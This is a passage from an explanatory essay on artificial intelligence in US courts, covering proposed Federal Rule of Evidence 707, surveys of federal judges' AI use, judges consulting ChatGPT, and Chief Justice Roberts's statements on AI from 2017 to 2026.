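Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It went out for public comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafted the rule, reported that of 59 written comments, 3 supported it outright, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts.

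The federal government's own lawyers disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee in May 2026 that it preferred to have no rule because the problem had not appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She made a useful distinction between a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and one that goes through the copy to identify patterns or infer relationships, which does an expert's work. Owens's argument is stronger because she was describing current cases, while the department was mainly saying that judges can already cope.

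The committee took no final action on 7 May but redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", using the 2020 definition. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, but a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests, in exceptional cases. Under the draft commentary, judges would also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have had access to the system, which is close to what Pickett had to fight for.

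The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above the drafters sent the proposal back for more study in June. The drafters planned to question technologists and trial lawyers at their autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Bellin wrote in October that the proposal had not survived public comment. That is true of the published version, but the drafters had kept the redraft under consideration in May.

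Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis even if it had been in force, because his case was in state court and most federal evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. The rule would not have governed TrueAllele's use against Pickett either, since the prosecutors called Perlin as an expert.

The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI that could make facts harder to find. It has seen few so far. Of 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey, 15 had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. One response described a defendant who had fabricated a recording that got someone else indicted.

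### Judges who use AI themselves

In 2017 the programs mostly reached judges through laboratories, lawyers and corrections staff, but judges now use them on their own computers. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

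The most common use was legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Legal research helps judges with the law, so it belongs with judicial decision-making, though it falls well short of recommending a ruling. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reported that one judge in three permits or encourages staff to use AI, while 20% forbid it and nearly 18% discourage it. With 112 responses, the 60% figure could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance alone, and judges who ignored the email may use AI more or less than those who replied.

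National guidance is cautious and leaves much to each court. Interim guidance from July 2025 permits federal courts to use and test AI, tells them to verify its output, and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, according to an October 2025 letter to Senator Charles Grassley from Robert Conrad, who directs the federal courts' administrative office. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, planned no standing orders on AI but that lawyers who cite non-existent cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

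Grassley had written to the courts because two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had withdrawn error-filled rulings in July 2025. Each said that someone on his staff had used an AI tool for a draft that was issued before the usual checks. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case.

Other judges have consulted a language model openly. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 federal appeal, an insurer refused to defend a landscaper over an injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The case seemed to depend on whether that work was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT and got the answer that it was. In a separate opinion, he suggested that such programs might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. The court decided the appeal on another ground, so ChatGPT's answer did not affect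 the result.

Newsom had asked about the meaning of a contract, but in *Ross v. United States* in 2025, Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, asked ChatGPT a question much closer to fact-finding. The prosecution had charged a woman with cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car on a very hot day, and the judges disagreed about whether the evidence proved that the dog had been in danger. Deahl thought the danger was common knowledge. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful. It said yes, and he cited the answer in his dissent. The majority overturned the conviction. Under the redrafted Rule 707, a prosecutor who offered the same answer at a federal trial without an expert would need proof that it was reliable, but the draft does not cover a judge who consults ChatGPT while writing an opinion.

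## What has Roberts said about AI since 2017?

Since his visit to Rensselaer, Roberts has become much more specific about which parts of a court's work he thinks AI suits. His next remarks on technology concerned police searches, and he did not discuss AI in the courts at any length until the end of 2023.

### Police devices and a school graduation

On 26 July 2017 Roberts answered questions for about an hour at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. He thought rapidly advancing technology was one of the biggest challenges for the Supreme Court, according to the AP report *Chief Justice Roberts*. He said police now had devices that could see through walls, and wondered how this affected rules on house searches that dated from early English common law. The National Constitution Center quotes him asking whether using such a device from the street is the same as kicking down the door.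 He also said that an iPhone holds far more private information than most desk drawers, so the constitutional limits on searches should protect it.

In these examples, technology raises new legal questions for judges. Jackson had asked about machines that help judges answer questions, and Roberts's reply about "how the judiciary goes about doing things" also seemed to concern the courts' own work. The Wellington remarks therefore provide little direct evidence of what he meant in April.

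Roberts's examples are slight evidence against Liptak's guess that he had been thinking of Loomis. The Court had turned down Loomis's petition a month earlier, so Roberts had less reason to avoid the subject, but he still talked about phones and sensors rather than sentencing software. The evidence is only slight because he was describing challenges for the Supreme Court, which had just declined to take up the issue of sentencing software.

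Roberts also told the Wellington audience that none of the justices was an expert on technology and that lawyers would have to explain it to them. When he spoke to a group of federal judges from the Fourth Circuit, he was asked how the Court was handling cybersecurity problems, including those AI causes. He called Justice Clarence Thomas the most technologically sophisticated of his colleagues and said, "I do what he tells me to do," Dallas reports in *Memorable moments from Chief Justice John Roberts' remarks to 4th Circuit judges*.

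In June 2018 Roberts spoke at his daughter's graduation from a Catholic school in Bethesda, Maryland, and this time he discussed AI by name. He told the graduates, "I worry that we will start thinking like machines," and said he was not afraid that machines would start to think like people. According to ABA Journal's *'Beware the robots,' chief justice tells high school graduates*, he was talking about companies that use AI to suggest what people should read and watch, based on their past choices. He thought this narrowed people's minds. He also warned that politicians who let machines tell them what voters want to hear could become followers instead of leaders. He advised the graduates to put away books and phones for half an hour a day and think.

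The reported speech is not about courts, but a judge could follow a machine's advice too readily for much the same reasons as a politician. Roberts himself raised that danger eight years later.

### The 2023 year-end report

The chief justice publishes a report on the federal courts every 31 December. Roberts devoted the 2023 report to AI, 13 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then lawyers had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases generated by chatbots, a practice he called "always a bad idea".

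The passage closest to Loomis's case is about courts using AI to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. Roberts called these predictions "largely discretionary decisions" and wrote that using AI for them had led to concerns about due process, reliability and possible bias, as quoted in *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts* (Calvert, 2024). Loomis had complained about due process, and ProPublica about bias. Roberts did not say whether he shared these concerns, which is what one would expect from a judge who might have to rule on them.

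His word "discretionary" also places risk assessment with judicial decision-making rather than fact-finding. In 2017 he had given a single answer to Jackson's question about both. This time he discussed tools of the kind used on Loomis and treated them as a source of unease.

Roberts used tennis to explain why judges would not become obsolete. He wrote that many tournaments have replaced line judges with cameras, and that a line call involves no discretion because "the ball either did or did not hit the line", but legal questions often involve "gray areas" that need human judgement. The passage appears in *John Roberts' annual report for the Supreme Court is obsessed with the*, an Associated Press article (Sherman, 2024).

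The tennis comparison works well for sentencing, because no instrument could have measured the correct number of years for Loomis. It works less well for fact-finding, because many disputed facts are as definite as a line call but much harder to observe. Loomis either was or was not driving during the shooting, and Judge Horne had no discretion about which was true. He had two conflicting accounts and no instrument that could show which was right. A machine may help with such questions, as TrueAllele does with DNA, without being able to settle them. The tennis comparison leaves out these questions, although they were the first thing Jackson had asked about.

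Roberts described how judges gauge the sincerity of a defendant's allocution, the statement a defendant may make before sentencing. A judge may notice "a quivering voice" or a brief break in eye contact. This is probably the weakest part of his case. When the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in 2006, they found that people could tell lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging remorse is not quite the same task, but I would be surprised if judges were much better at it. A defendant may still want to speak to a person who can show mercy, which is a better reason for having a human judge than the judge's ability to spot nervousness.

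His argument about appeals is more convincing. Appeal judges often have to decide whether a trial judge abused their discretion, or how the law should develop in a new area. Roberts wrote that AI "can inform but not make" the second kind of decision. Such a decision is partly a choice about what the law ought to be, so someone would have to give even a very capable program the authority to make it.

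Roberts was more positive about other uses of AI. He said it could tell people who cannot afford a lawyer which court forms they need, how to fill them in and where to take them. He also thought legal research might soon be "unimaginable" without AI, and that AI could help courts resolve cases faster and more cheaply, according to TimesLIVE's *US Supreme Court's Roberts urges caution as AI reshapes legal field* (2024). But he warned lawyers that giving confidential information to an AI tool might later weaken a claim of legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a client secret.

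Roberts ended by writing that human judges "will be around for a while", but he predicted that AI would significantly affect judicial work, especially in trial courts. He also said that committees of federal judges would consider the use of AI in litigation, according to Howe's *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary, Roberts says*. That effort has since stalled, Law360 reported.

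The forecast is in the future tense, which is odd given that Roberts said in 2017 that the day was already here. The two statements are compatible, since a technology can arrive years before it changes much. But if he had meant in 2017 that AI was already helping judges decide cases, one might expect him to have mentioned that this had been happening for years. The forecast fits better with the longer version of his Rensselaer answer, in which he went on to talk about technology in general.

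### Praise and criticism

Accounts of the report differed in emphasis. CNN's *Roberts warns of AI dehumanizing the law in year-end report* led with his fears, while *Chief Justice Roberts weighs in on AI and the law* (2024), a technology column in The Akron Legal News, called him "pretty neutral" and the report "rather cogent". Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also admired the report's balance and described Roberts as neither alarmed nor captivated by AI. Calvert thought that training and ethics guidance would readily solve the problem of invented citations. That now looks optimistic, since two federal judges had to withdraw error-filled rulings in 2025 after their own staff used AI.

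The harshest reading came from the left-wing magazine The Nation. In *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced*, Mystal (2024) pointed out that Roberts had told senators at his confirmation hearing that a judge's job was "to call balls and strikes". If judges are umpires, a machine that calls balls and strikes is an obvious replacement for them, but if the law is full of grey areas, the comparison was poor to begin with.

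This is partly right, but Roberts's umpire comparison was mainly a promise not to take sides, and a judge can keep that promise while still having to use judgement. Mystal's stronger argument is about trust. Roberts had cited a "fairness gap", the finding that people think human judges are fairer than computers even when the computers get the answer right. Mystal replied that hardly anyone thinks the present justices are impartial. That overstates public distrust, but if trust is a reason for keeping human judges, that reason does weaken as people lose trust in them.

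Syracuse University College of Law's *The Hon. James E. Baker Reacts to Artificial Intelligence Comments* reports that Baker, a law professor who co-wrote an introduction to AI for federal judges, expects arguments over AI evidence to be more difficult than the early ones over DNA because the models are so complex. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which law professor Eric Posner compared Roberts's forecast with growing evidence that AI is gaining a foothold in judging. Like Roberts, Posner thought AI was unlikely to replace judges soon.

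### Georgetown and Rice

On 12 May 2025 Roberts told about 400 graduating law students at Georgetown University in Washington that he expected AI to revolutionise the profession. He imagined a program writing an opinion in his own voice and called the prospect "a real brave new world". But he did not think machines would replace judges. Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn't Be Personal* (2025) reports him as saying that a machine would not be able to make sensitive decisions about whether a defendant should go to jail.

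This is firmer than the 2023 report, where he only noted that such predictions worried people. The decision he described is also the one Horne faced when he ruled out probation for Loomis. As a claim about what AI can do, the remark is doubtful, since a program can easily produce a yes or no. The question is whether the answer would be good and whether anyone should be bound by it. The remark doesn't contradict what Roberts said at Rensselaer, because Jackson had asked about machines that assist and he was now talking about machines that take over. Both remarks fit the Loomis case, in which a judge saw a score and passed the sentence himself.

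Roberts gave the students little detail about their own future work. "The skills to be a good lawyer, they evolve," he said, according to Georgetown Law's *A 'Basic Proposition'* (2025). He was more specific on 17 March 2026, in a conversation with Lee Rosenthal, a federal trial judge, at Rice University in Houston. According to the university's *Inside the court*, he said people thinking of law school had to realise that it was "going to be a different job", in which they would hand research to AI. He said AI would make mistakes, "but so do young lawyers".

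The comparison with young lawyers suggests that Roberts sees AI as a junior assistant whose work someone senior will check. But senior lawyers learned to catch mistakes by doing the research themselves when they were young, which is a problem for the profession if AI now does that research.

Roberts suggested at Rice that judges would need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with what AI tells them, and he called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge", according to *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He was applying the worry from his 2018 graduation speech to judges. He described a danger that they would keep their jobs but stop using their own judgement.

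It also complicates the distinction he drew in 2023, when he wrote that AI could inform certain decisions but not make them. If a judge needs courage to reject a program's advice, the advice does more than inform the decision. A judge might give in because anyone who releases a defendant despite a high risk score will have to explain that choice if the defendant commits another crime, while a judge who follows the score can cite it as a reason. Federal judges have life tenure, so they can resist this pressure more easily than trial judges in Wisconsin and many other states, who have to win elections.

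Courage is only part of the remedy, however. It helps a judge who already has a reason to doubt a program's answer. But a judge who cannot see how the program reached that answer, as Horne could not with COMPAS, may never find such a reason.

### His remarks and the Court's rulings

None of these statements is law, because Roberts writes the year-end report as head of the federal courts and spoke for himself at the universities. His opinions for the Supreme Court are binding, but those on technology have mostly concerned searches. In *Riley v. California* in 2014, he wrote for a unanimous Court that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. In *Carpenter v. United States*, decided two weeks after the 2018 graduation speech, he wrote for a five-justice majority that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records.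 Both rulings fit what he said in Wellington about privacy, but neither deals with software that advises a judge.

Roberts's vote on Loomis's petition is unknown. The Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons, and it does not normally publish the justices' votes on such petitions. A defendant who challenges a risk score today could quote Roberts's sentence about due process, reliability and bias, but no court would have to follow it. His view that a machine should not decide who goes to jail also does not show how he would vote in a case like Loomis's, where a human judge made the decision and said the score had not changed it.
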